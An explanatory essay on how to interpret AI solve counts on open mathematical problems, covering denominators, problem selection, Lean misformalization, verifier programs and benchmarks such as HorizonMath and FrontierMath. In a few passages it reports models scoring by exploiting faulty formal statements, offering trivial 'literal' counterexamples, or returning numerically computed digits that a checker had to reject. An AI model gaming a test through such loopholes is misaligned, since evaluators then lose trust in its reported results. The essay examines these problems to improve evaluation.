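# How to read AI solve counts on open mathematical problems

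## What a solve count on open problems reports

A solve count is the number of open mathematical problems that a model has solved, according to an AI developer or an outside evaluator. Such counts became common in 2026, when language models began to settle questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. That October, OpenAI published 372 results after giving a model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures, and the best model settled 2.

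The solve rate is the solve count divided by the number of problems the testers gave the model. It was about 9% for OpenAI's release and 3% for the Erdős test. The two groups chose different problems, accepted different things as solutions and spent different amounts on each try, so these rates don't show that OpenAI's October model was three times as good.

### The terms, worked on one problem

An open problem is a mathematical question with no known published solution when someone tests a model on it. Many open problems are conjectures, which are precise statements that somebody suspects are true but nobody has proved. Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for the number of questions he left behind, posed one of his first in 1931. It concerns sets of *n* different positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, {1, 2,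 4, 8} has 16 possible selections (counting the empty one), and their sums run from 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has 16 different sums, but its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number *N* in any such set satisfies *N* ≥ *c*·2ⁿ, where *c* > 0 is a constant that is the same for every set and every *n*.

A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. For example, a weaker version of Erdős's bound has a short proof. The 2ⁿ selections all have different sums, and every sum lies between 0 and *nN*. So 2ⁿ ≤ *nN* + 1, which means *N* ≥ (2ⁿ − 1)/*n*. This holds for sets of any size, which checking examples could not establish.

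Resolving a conjecture means proving or disproving it, and either adds 1 to a solve count. Sometimes one example is enough for a disproof. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so a single such number that isn't would disprove it. One set cannot disprove Erdős's conjecture, because any single set satisfies the bound if *c* is small enough. A disproof needs a family of sets that eventually drops below every fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found such a family in 2026, as Adamczewski and Bloom report.

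Evaluators often want a computer to check the argument. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can do that, and formalization is the translation of a statement or a proof into such a language. Goldbach's conjecture in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. In a prove-or-disprove test, the model must fully prove the statement or its negation. A formal statement can differ from the original problem, an error called a misformalization. For example, without `2 < n →`, the statement would be false because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A model could then disprove it in a few lines without resolving Goldbach's conjecture.

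An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, using a tool, reading the result and acting again. The basic agent in *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) had a command line, a text editor, Lean, some algebra software and a way to check its remaining time and money. An agent like this working on Erdős's sums might write a program to search for thrifty sets of up to ten numbers, look for a pattern, draft a proof in Lean and use the error messages to fix it.

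An attempt is one run of this kind on one problem, from the prompt to a verdict or a limit. The budget is the most that one attempt may use, in money, computing or working time. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture in two of four attempts, at $405 and $1,384. That is one solved problem, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because both attempts exceeded the test's official budget of $300 per attempt. With a budget of $500, the score might have been 3 out of 68.

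### Why evaluators turned to unsolved problems

For years evaluators tested models on problems with an answer key, which made grading easy because a program could compare the model's final answer with the stored one. But models kept reaching near-perfect scores on these tests. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a 2025 account of this progression. In 2024 AI labs were still reporting scores on grade-school word problems. Models then reached near-perfect scores on a set of high-school competition problems, and later on the AIME, an American olympiad qualifier. By mid-2025 one had reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

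FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, was supposed to remain useful for longer. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose setters know the answers. According to its launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on Tier 4 (97.6% in the detailed results), while two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models scored 87.8% in the same comparison. A stronger successor to Astra could gain at most 2.4 points, so the test can no longer show how much stronger it is.

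Answer keys also leak. If a solution is in a model's training data, a correct answer may come from memory. An open problem has no complete solution for a model to reproduce, which is partly why Adamczewski and Bloom chose open problems. They give more weight to a simpler reason, which is that people want to know whether AI can move a research field forward, and success on open problems shows this directly.

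Open problems have no answer key, so somebody has to find another way to grade solutions. Nor can anyone guarantee that a problem has an answer of the required form. *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of a separate collection of unsolved problems, uses Goldbach's conjecture as an example. A counterexample would be easy to check, but if the conjecture is true, none exists, and a model's failure to find one is uninformative. Epoch AI therefore excluded such tasks from the collection.

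Open problems also become less useful as tests once someone publishes a solution, because a later model can look it up. Epoch AI removes solved problems from its collection and accepts that the collection will give no score for comparing models. For tests meant to produce a score, Adamczewski suggests dropping every conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

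First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, offers a middle way between open problems and published ones. Its contributors supply problems that they have solved in their own research but never posted anywhere, so every problem has a solution that the model cannot have read. But the supply is small and grading is slow. Adamczewski and Bloom report that one round of ten problems kept a pool of thirty referees busy with 39 submissions.

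### Lists, tallies and scores

Solve counts reach the public in three forms, which differ in how much of the fraction they disclose.

The simplest solve count is a list of announced successes. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from 1 August 2026, lists ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens in total.

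For a running tally, someone instead keeps a public list of problems and changes the status of each one when a solution turns up. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, does this for Erdős's questions on erdosproblems.com. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems whose status went from "open" to "solved" from January 2024 through August 2025, on a list that had grown to nearly 1,000.

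In the third form, the evaluator chooses the set of problems before any model sees them and then reports the results for all of them. *OEIS Open* is a set of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The best model that Adamczewski ran on the full set resolved 147.

| Form of claim | Numerator | Denominator | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of successes (OpenAI's ten results) | Given, as a selection | Not given | No limit given, only the cost of finding the ten solutions |
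| Running tally (erdosproblems.com) | Given, for all solvers together | Length of the list is public; number of problems tried is unknown | None; each solver spends what they like |
| Score on a fixed set (*OEIS Open*) | 147 | 492 | $50 per attempt, one attempt per conjecture |

The number of solves also depends on the counting rule. OpenAI presents its ten items as "new results", and not all of them resolve a conjecture. The sphere packing item, for instance, improves the upper bound on how densely spheres can fill space, but the exact density remains unknown in most dimensions. Another item settles two numbered Erdős problems. The same announcement could therefore count as fewer than ten solves or more than ten.

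The tally has the opposite problem, because its numerator includes too much. Some of the 111 problems had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone found or checked the old proof. The figure of 111 out of 1,000 also isn't anyone's solve rate, because nobody knows which problems people seriously tried, and new problems were added while the solved ones accumulated.

OpenAI's October release lists successes, but this time the company also gave the approximate number of problems tried. An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study had asked for this a week earlier. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), call on AI labs to explain how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also reports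 that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Because that average covers only the successes, it doesn't show how long the model worked on the problems it failed to solve.

### Four shortcomings and a fifth

The best-known complaint about this kind of evidence comes from Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tao gave a public lecture on AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, and a recording accompanies the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). In a few lines of the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao presents the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some tools, at some expense, with some human supervision, can do some tasks with some success rate. People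 who fill in each "some" differently end up arguing about different claims. Tao adds that most of the public evidence did not come from controlled conditions and leaves several of these blanks empty. Adamczewski and Bloom sorted these remarks into four numbered shortcomings and added a fifth of their own.

The first problem with solve counts is reporting bias. In Tao's words, "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each to find. Suppose every failed attempt also cost $200. If the company tried 20 problems, the solve rate was 50% and each solution cost $400 with failures included. If it tried 1,000, the rate was 1% and each solution cost $20,000. The announcement is consistent with both scenarios. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* likewise objected that the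 $2,000 total does not cover the problems that the model tried and failed to solve.

Undisclosed costs can also mislead readers about a single solved problem. GPT-6 Astra settled one of the 68 Erdős conjectures in all six of its attempts and another in one of three, but the two would look the same on a list of successes. A reader who wanted to repeat a result would need to know the number of attempts as well as the price of the successful one.

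A solve may also depend on human guidance. A mathematician who suggests a promising lemma, or tells the model to give up on a bad approach, may have done the hard part. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, there was little room for steering. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders must rely on the company's statement for the rest.

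Contamination, the fourth shortcoming, occurs when a solution, or most of one, is in the model's training data or in sources it can look up. In the most extreme case, the model repeats a full published solution. This can happen even with a problem marked "open", since some of the 111 status changes were due to old proofs. In a milder case, the model combines known techniques in a new way, which is also how mathematicians do much of their good work. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that it is often hard to tell where a solution falls between these cases, and that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. Choosing open problems rules out the crudest copying, but experts still have to judge the rest.

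Tao also mentions "non-scientific incentives", though not in the numbered list. These seem relevant because a company that announces a solve count is usually selling the model that produced it.

The fifth shortcoming, which Adamczewski had already raised in *OEIS Open*, is that announcements rarely compare different models on the same problems. On the same 68 Erdős conjectures, with the same budget of $300, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% and GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, resolved none. But GPT-5.5 also resolved 26% of the integer-sequence conjectures on a budget of $50 each, and comparing that figure with GPT-6 Astra's 3% would make the older model look far better.

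## Choosing the problems and fixing the denominator

A single AI agent can have very different solve rates on different problem sets. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues report results for AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-writing system they built at Google DeepMind. Its strongest agent solved 2 of 4 open problems in algebraic geometry (50%), 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (9%) and 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems (2.5%). To interpret any of these rates, a reader has to know where the problems came from and what the testers counted as one problem.

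The agent starts from a Lean file that contains a conjecture, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Ten copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, edit the file and read Lean's error messages after each edit. They share a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look. They can also pass small steps to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that proves olympiad problems in Lean. The agent stops when a complete proof or disproof passes a final check or when it reaches a limit.

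### From 2,649 conjectures to 492

A source list is the collection from which testers choose their problems. For the integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues used a source list of 2,649 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). They asked Gemini to select 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated theorem proving. A Gemini-based agent then translated the 500 into Lean. A Lean upgrade made eight translations unusable, which left 492.

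The agent solved 44 of these, or 8.9%. This rate doesn't apply to all 2,649 conjectures, because Gemini chose partly by how solvable a conjecture looked. If Gemini has any skill at this, the selected conjectures are easier to prove than the rejected ones. There is some evidence that language models have this skill. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) had a model score conjectures in advance for how likely they were to be resolved soon. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures that other models later claimed to prove and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. The scores of the two groups overlapped a lot, so they were only a weak predictor.

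The other criteria complicate the picture. Excluding famous problems probably raised the solve rate too, since many people have already failed at those. But excluding trivial conjectures lowered it, because a model would have solved most of them. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. The rate on the full list would be

(44 + *s*) / 2,649,

where *s* is the number of solutions the agent would have found among the other 2,157 conjectures. Suppose it solved 2% of them. Then *s* is about 43 and the overall rate is 3.3%. If the rejected pile was full of easy conjectures and the agent solved 20% of it, the overall rate would be 18%, twice the published one. All that the 44 solutions guarantee is a rate of at least 1.7%. The testers could have narrowed this down by drawing 100 of the rejected conjectures at random and running the agent on those as well.

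Losing eight conjectures to the Lean upgrade matters much less. The loss was unrelated to whether the agent could solve them, and counting all eight as failures would only lower the rate to 8.8%. The exclusion would be more worrying if the testers had made it after seeing the results.

The count of 44 is also somewhat uncertain. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that all their Lean proofs are in a public repository, but Adamczewski found only 38 OEIS proofs there. Outsiders can therefore check proofs for 38 of the 492 problems, or 7.7%, and have to take the other six on trust. The gap is small, but anyone reproducing the count would need to know which six are missing.

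Reviewers confirmed that each of the 44 solved conjectures had a faithful Lean statement and no earlier proof, but they did not report the same check for the 448 unsolved ones. If some of those have faulty Lean statements, the denominator includes failed attempts at problems other than the original OEIS conjectures.

### Nine statements, seven problems, four solutions

For the Erdős run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures held in early February 2026, whatever their apparent difficulty. Formal Conjectures is an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains, and its contributors had translated only some of the more than 1,200 Erdős problems catalogued on Bloom's website. Volunteers translate what is convenient to state in Lean, so the selection was still biased, as Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge.

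Adamczewski and Bloom note that the 353 items described as problems are formal statements, which include separate parts of the same problem and variants from the commentary around it. The agent resolved nine of these statements, which belong to seven numbered problems. Adamczewski and Bloom judge that it unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

Problem #12 contributed two of the nine. It concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The first part is whether such a set can always have at least a fixed multiple of √*N* members up to *N*. The second is, in effect, whether it can have nearly *N*, meaning at least *N*^(1−ε) for every ε > 0 once *N* is large enough. The second condition is stronger, so a proof of the second part settles both. For *N* = 1,000,000, √*N* is 1,000, while *N*^0.9 is about 251,000. The agent found separate proofs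 because the parts were listed in the library as separate theorems. A third part is unsolved, so #12 as a whole is still open.

Problem #741 also contributed two statements, and one of them shows how much a count can depend on a single word. Let *A* + *A* be the set of all sums of two members of *A*. Erdős asked whether, if *A* + *A* has positive density, one can always split *A* into two parts whose sum sets both have positive density. The density of a set is the limit, as *N* grows, of the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to it. When this share has no limit, mathematicians use the upper density, the highest value the share keeps coming close to, or the lower density, the lowest such value.

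The agent first disproved the version in which the density has to converge to one value. Bloom suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that version. The version with lower density is still open. Someone could therefore have counted a proof, a disproof or both, but Tsoukalas and colleagues counted this part once.

For #138, the agent answered only a side question that Erdős had also asked, and the main problem remains open. For #26, Erdős's question already had a simple counterexample, and the agent proved a stronger result by disproving a weaker claim. Adamczewski and Bloom count #26 among the four unambiguous resolutions, together with #125, #152 and #846. If only questions that Erdős himself asked are counted, #26 is excluded and the total is three.

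| What counts as one | Solved | Attempted | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal statement | 9 | 353 | 2.5% |
| A numbered problem with at least one statement resolved | 7 | Not reported; at most 351 | At least 2.0% |
| A numbered problem unambiguously resolved | 4 | Not reported; at most 351 | At least 1.1% |

The 353 statements come from at most 351 problems, because #12 and #741 each account for at least two statements. The true number of problems could be much lower. If it were 250, for example, the last two rates would be 2.8% and 1.6%. Dividing 4 by 353 would be a mistake, because 4 is a count of problems and 353 is a count of statements.

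The same ambiguity affects other provers. *h1* (2026) lists eight targets from Formal Conjectures that its system proved. Each is a specific variant with a specific formal statement, and the system proved two of them only after its developers had corrected the statement. One of the eight is a different variant of #138, so two systems have each gained a point for this problem without settling its main question.

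Tsoukalas and colleagues later gave the nine statements that their full agent had resolved to a much simpler agent, which only edits the file and reads Lean's error messages. It solved all nine, which shows that the full agent's extra machinery wasn't necessary for these proofs. But they had selected these nine because an agent had already solved them, so the result doesn't show how many of the 353 statements the simple agent would have solved. It might have solved fewer than nine, if it had missed some of these on a single try, or more, if it had solved others that the full agent missed.

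### A random sample from recent papers

Jenne and colleagues wanted to study AI mathematics without choosing promising problems. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from new papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before publication. A program extracts the conjectures, and a language model classifies each one as open or not. Most of the papers date from February 2026 or later.

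They used the collection as it stood on 21 June and filtered it in several steps:

| Step | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from papers | 3,738 |
| A small model judges the conjecture to be open | 3,030 |
| The paper's main subject is mathematics | 2,261 |
| A stronger model also judges the conjecture to be open | 1,924 |

They then picked 200 papers at random from those with at least one remaining conjecture and took one random conjecture from each. This prevents a few papers with long lists of conjectures from dominating the sample. A paper with ten conjectures had the same chance of selection as a paper with one, so each of its conjectures was a tenth as likely to enter the sample as the single conjecture in the other paper. The result is a solve rate for a typical paper's conjecture, which may differ from the rate for all 1,924 conjectures.

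Three OpenAI models worked through the sample in turn. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, with the full paper and web search. The conjectures it left unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro along with the failed attempts, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro with both earlier attempts. The median cost per conjecture was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the pass.

| Pass | Conjectures tried | Claimed counterexamples | Claimed proofs | Share claimed |
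|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% |
| All passes | 200 | 70 | 55 | 62.5% |

Because the sample is random, its rate can be used to estimate the rate for the list it came from. The usual 95% margin of error for 200 independent draws is 1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375 / 200), or about 7 percentage points. If the testers had drawn a different 200 by the same method, the models would probably have claimed solutions to between 56% and 69% of them. No such calculation can extend a rate from the 492 OEIS conjectures to the 2,649, however many of the 492 a model tries.

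But a random sample only fixes the denominator, and the numerator here is poorly verified. Each of the 125 claimed solutions was reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that wrote it. No expert checked them, and nobody formalized them. About 84% passed the model's review, which would leave roughly 105 solutions, or 53% of the sample. Two copies of one model may make the same mistake, so this review is much weaker than a Lean check. Jenne and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates of newly solved open problems.

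Even a correct counterexample could miss the point of a conjecture. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another gave a one-vertex graph and labeled it a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed these conjectures may not have bothered to exclude such cases. Jenne and colleagues had a model assess the counterexamples that had passed review, and it rated about 60% of those from the first two passes as examples any specialist would have tried early.

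This also helps explain why 62.5% is so far above the 2.5% on the Erdős statements. A conjecture in a four-month-old preprint is open, but perhaps nobody has spent more than a few hours on it. Jenne and colleagues similarly note that papers include conjectures nobody has attempted as well as ones the researchers expect to be within reach. A random sample of recent conjectures mostly measures performance on questions of this kind. It can't replace a set of problems that experts have tried and failed to solve, such as the 68 that Bloom chose for the Erdős test.

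### When one idea settles several problems

A solve rate treats every problem as a separate test, but mathematical problems often come in families, and one new method may settle a whole family at once. *LeanMarathon* (2026) includes an example in which a single method gives proofs for three Erdős problems (#164, #1196 and #1217), which a tally by problem number would count as three results.

Many of the conjectures in the OEIS set are related. Adamczewski found that the 492 conjectures concern 444 different sequences and that one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Another contributor, Peter Bala, proposed the same kind of conjecture for many sequences, namely that for every prime *p* ≥ 5 and all positive whole numbers *n* and *r*, the terms in positions *np*^*r* and *np*^(*r*−1) leave the same remainder when divided by *p*^(3*r*).

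The number of ways to choose half of 2*n* objects is a sequence with this property. With *p* = 5 and *n* = *r* = 1, the two terms, 252 and 2, differ by 250, which is a multiple of 5³ = 125. At least six of the costlier conjectures that models resolved in Adamczewski's runs have this form. The accepted proofs for two of them use strengthened versions of the same known result about binomial coefficients. A model that has the right technique for one such conjecture is more likely to resolve the others.

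When problems are related, a score is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent problems. If the 492 conjectures were independent, the margin of error on 8.9% would be about 2.5 percentage points. If they came in families of ten that were always solved or left unsolved together, there would be only about 49 independent tests, and the margin would be 8 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, since related conjectures can still differ in difficulty.

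Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid this in their Erdős test by choosing problems so that solving one wouldn't immediately solve another. Even so, seven of their 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which all the sums of two members are different. They would be surprised if a single insight settled all seven, but if one did, a model with 2 solves would then have 9, and its score would rise from 3% to 13%.

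They also made a deliberate exception for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colors it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the test has a separate conjecture for each value. Proving one disproves the other two, so a complete solution could add three points. Because this problem accounts for three conjectures and another accounts for two, the 68 conjectures cover only 65 numbered problems. Testers can handle such cases by reporting a second score that counts each family of related conjectures once, provided they define the families before they see the results.

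### Denominators that change

A published denominator can shrink after the test if the testers withdraw a problem because their grading method doesn't work. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection of unsolved problems because the programs that check the answers might have missed correct solutions. Epoch AI doesn't compute a score from this collection, but in a scored set of 50, a model with 5 solves would start at 10%. After two problems were withdrawn, it would rise to 5 of 48, or 10.4%, if it had solved neither of them, and fall to 3 of 48, or 6.3%, if it had solved both. The testers therefore need to say which problems they withdrew and rescore every model, including the ones they tested earlier.

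Faulty formal statements pose a similar problem. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that OEIS contributors found errors among the 492 soon after learning of the results. One Lean statement had confused two sequences. Another covered all natural numbers, although the original conjecture covered only positive ones, and a model disproved it by taking *n* = 0. Adamczewski recommends skepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5, since a faulty statement is often easy to resolve. This is an easy way to find suspicious solves, but it can't find a faulty statement that nobody has solved. If the testers repair a statement instead of removing it, the old results no longer apply and every model needs a new attempt.

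Problems can also turn out to have been solved already. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. The headline count was 13, or 1.9%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that this is not a rate of successful proofs. The 13 include solutions found in the existing literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four autonomously, which would be 0.6% of the 700.

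The fair correction is to remove problems that already had published answers from both the numerator and the denominator. Jenne and colleagues found that nine of the conjectures their models had proved were already settled in a revised or later paper. Removing the nine from the numerator alone gives 116 of 200, or 58%, while removing them from both gives 116 of 191, or 61%. This correction is still incomplete because they report the check only for proofs. If ten of the 75 unresolved conjectures also had published answers, the rate would be 116 of 181, or 64%. Three of the nine proofs also contained an argument of the model's own, and a tester could reasonably decide to keep those.

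It is not always clear whether a problem has already been solved. When DeepMind shared its agent's answer to #846, one of the four unambiguous solutions, participants on Bloom's website pointed out that the answer also follows from an argument in earlier work by three mathematicians. The three hadn't presented that work as a solution to #846, so the problem still counted as open, though much of the mathematics was already available.

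The most predictable change comes from the test itself, because the proofs it produces can end up in a later model's training data. Adamczewski's remedy is to drop the conjectures whose proofs may be in that data and rescore all models on the rest. Suppose a new model's training data ended in June 2026, after DeepMind had announced its 44 OEIS solutions but before Adamczewski released his. That would leave 448 conjectures. The model that resolved 147 of the original 492 would keep between 103 and 147 of its solves, depending on how many it shared with AlphaProof Nexus, and would score between 23% and 33%. AlphaProof Nexus would score zero, because every conjecture it solved would have been dropped.

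This side effect gets worse with time. By late August 2026, the models in Adamczewski's runs had together settled 160 of the 492 conjectures. For a model trained on data from after that date, at most 332 are clean, and every earlier model has a score of zero on those. If the new model solved 33 of them, its 10% rate would look worse than the old 30%, even though all its predecessors had missed or never tried those 33. For a fair comparison, the testers would have to rerun the older models on the same 332 conjectures with the same budget, and record exactly which statements were in the set. Formal Conjectures helps with the record by keeping numbered versions of its statements and fixed subsets for evaluation.

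## Deciding which answers count as solutions

After choosing the problems, testers need a rule for which answers pass, and this rule can change a score severalfold. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 10 of the 113 problems in the HorizonMath test. If the testers had accepted every answer with the right numerical value, the count would have been 60.

Testers use four main methods to check answers without an answer key. Each can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative).

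| Method | What a pass establishes | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Main cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof in Lean | The formal statement is true, or it is false | The statement differs from the original problem | A correct argument that the model couldn't formalize | Writing and comparing statements |
| Verifier program | The submitted object has the properties that the program tests | The program tests less than the problem asks | A correct answer in a form the program can't handle | Writing a program for each problem |
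| Expert referees | Two or three specialists found no serious error | An error they overlooked | A correct proof they couldn't follow | The specialists' time |
| Model judges | A language model found no serious error | An error that the judge missed | A correct proof that the judge misread | Computing, plus experts to test the judges |

None of these methods shows that a solution is new, which takes a separate search of the literature.

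### Formal proof in Lean

Lean checks every step of a submitted proof or disproof against a fixed set of logical rules. A pass means the result follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if no person has understood the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only Lean proofs for their 68 Erdős conjectures, so a model that finds a correct proof but can't write it in Lean gets no credit.

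The guarantee covers only the formal statement, and some of Lean's conventions make misformalizations easy to overlook. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0. The harmless-looking claim that (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n* therefore fails in Lean at *n* = 0.

A few such errors can account for most of the solves on a hard test. Suppose 25 of 500 statements are faulty in a way that makes them easy, and the model resolves all 25. If it also resolves 14 of the 475 sound statements, about 3%, its reported score is 39 of 500, or 7.8%, and almost two thirds of its solves are spurious. If it instead resolved half of the sound statements, the same 25 errors would make up less than a tenth of its solves.

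Someone who knows the original problem therefore has to compare it with the formal statement, at least for every solve. This step is easy to skip. In October 2026, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Misformalization can also lower a model's solve count. If the translator drops a necessary assumption, the formal statement becomes stronger than the original conjecture, and the model may fail to settle it even though it could have proved the original. Testers rarely notice the error, because they have little reason to reread a statement that nobody solved.

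Correct arguments also fail when Lean's library lacks the results they use. A mathematician writing an ordinary proof can cite a published theorem in one line, but in Lean the theorem has to be in Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics, or the model has to prove it from what is there. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a heat equation driven by random noise. Solvers could assume, as an extension of results from a recent paper, that the equation has a unique solution. One AI system solved the problem with a new approach that impressed the referees. If a Lean proof had been required, somebody would first have had to define the equation and its solutions formally. The system would then have had to formalize everything it cited that Mathlib lacks, and on a limited budget it might have scored zero.

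A Lean score therefore measures skill at both finding an argument and formalizing it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as one reason for not using Lean in its collection of unsolved problems. Another is that nobody can predict how much work it will take to formalize an unknown solution. Bloom, who also sits on Epoch AI's editorial board for that collection, writes that in many areas formalizing an argument is much harder than finding an intuitive path that seems to work.

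Checking a proof in Lean takes only computer time, and the check is equally strict no matter how many proofs there are. Most of the human work goes into writing the formal statements and comparing them with the original problems.

### Verifier programs and HorizonMath

Some problems ask for an object instead of a proof, and a program can test whether a submitted object has the required properties. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of symbols exactly once. Mathematicians have long looked for three such squares, each orthogonal to the other two. Finding them may be extremely hard or impossible, but a laptop can check three proposed squares in well under a second.

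Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 problems that are easy to check in this way and called the set HorizonMath. AI agents compiled a long list from the research literature, and experts cut it down. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program then tests the answer in one of three ways:

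- **Existence.** The program checks every required property, as with the Latin squares.
- **Improvement.** The program checks whether the object beats the best published one. For example, one problem asks for an arrangement of 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes that covers as little area as possible. The published record was 0.11481, and a model reached 0.10915.
- **Closed form.** The model proposes an exact formula for a constant that mathematicians can only compute numerically. The program evaluates the formula and compares it with the known value, usually to 20 decimal digits.

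These passes establish different things. Three valid Latin squares would settle the existence question. The triangle arrangement is a new record, but it doesn't show what the smallest possible area is, and someone may beat it later. A matching formula is strong evidence but not a proof. The prompts give at most five significant digits of the constant, and a wrong formula tuned to those would have roughly one chance in 10¹⁵ of matching another fifteen by luck. But near misses do exist in mathematics. For example, the integral of cos(2*x*)·cos(*x*)·cos(*x*/2)·cos(*x*/3)⋯ from zero to infinity agrees with π/8 to more than 40 decimal places but doesn't equal it.

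A model could get the correct value by computing the constant numerically and returning the digits, so HorizonMath forbids numerical integration, infinite series and similar shortcuts, and uses a language model to check each answer for them. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex gave 60 answers that passed the numerical test, the figure cited at the start of this section, but the checker rejected 50 of them, leaving a score of 10. The same model at its maximum setting gave 29 that passed, and the checker rejected 16, leaving 13. Without the rule, the Codex configuration would have scored far higher than the maximum setting instead of slightly lower. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can also make mistakes, either accepting a subtle loophole or rejecting an unusual but legitimate formula.

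The best result was 13 solves on 113 problems, or 11.5%. (The paper gives 15 solves in one passage, but its figures for token use imply 13.) Seven of the 13 were among the ten calibration problems, which already have known solutions. On the 103 unsolved problems, the model solved six, or 5.8%, and domain experts verified all six results. Four are formulas and two are improved records, so a tester who counted only settled questions would leave out the records and report 4 of 103, or 3.9%.

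### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, also relies on verifiers. It grew from 14 problems in the pilot version to 50 in July 2026. Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board placed each in one of four tiers:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | It answers a question at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on |
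| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper were this good |
| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it |

The tiers matter because a plain count gives a Breakthrough the same weight as a Moderately Interesting result. The first problem that AI solved was in the lowest tier. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a question that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed in 2019 and failed to answer. Epoch AI removed the problem in July 2026 because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough, so a count of solves on the current list omits a correct solution.

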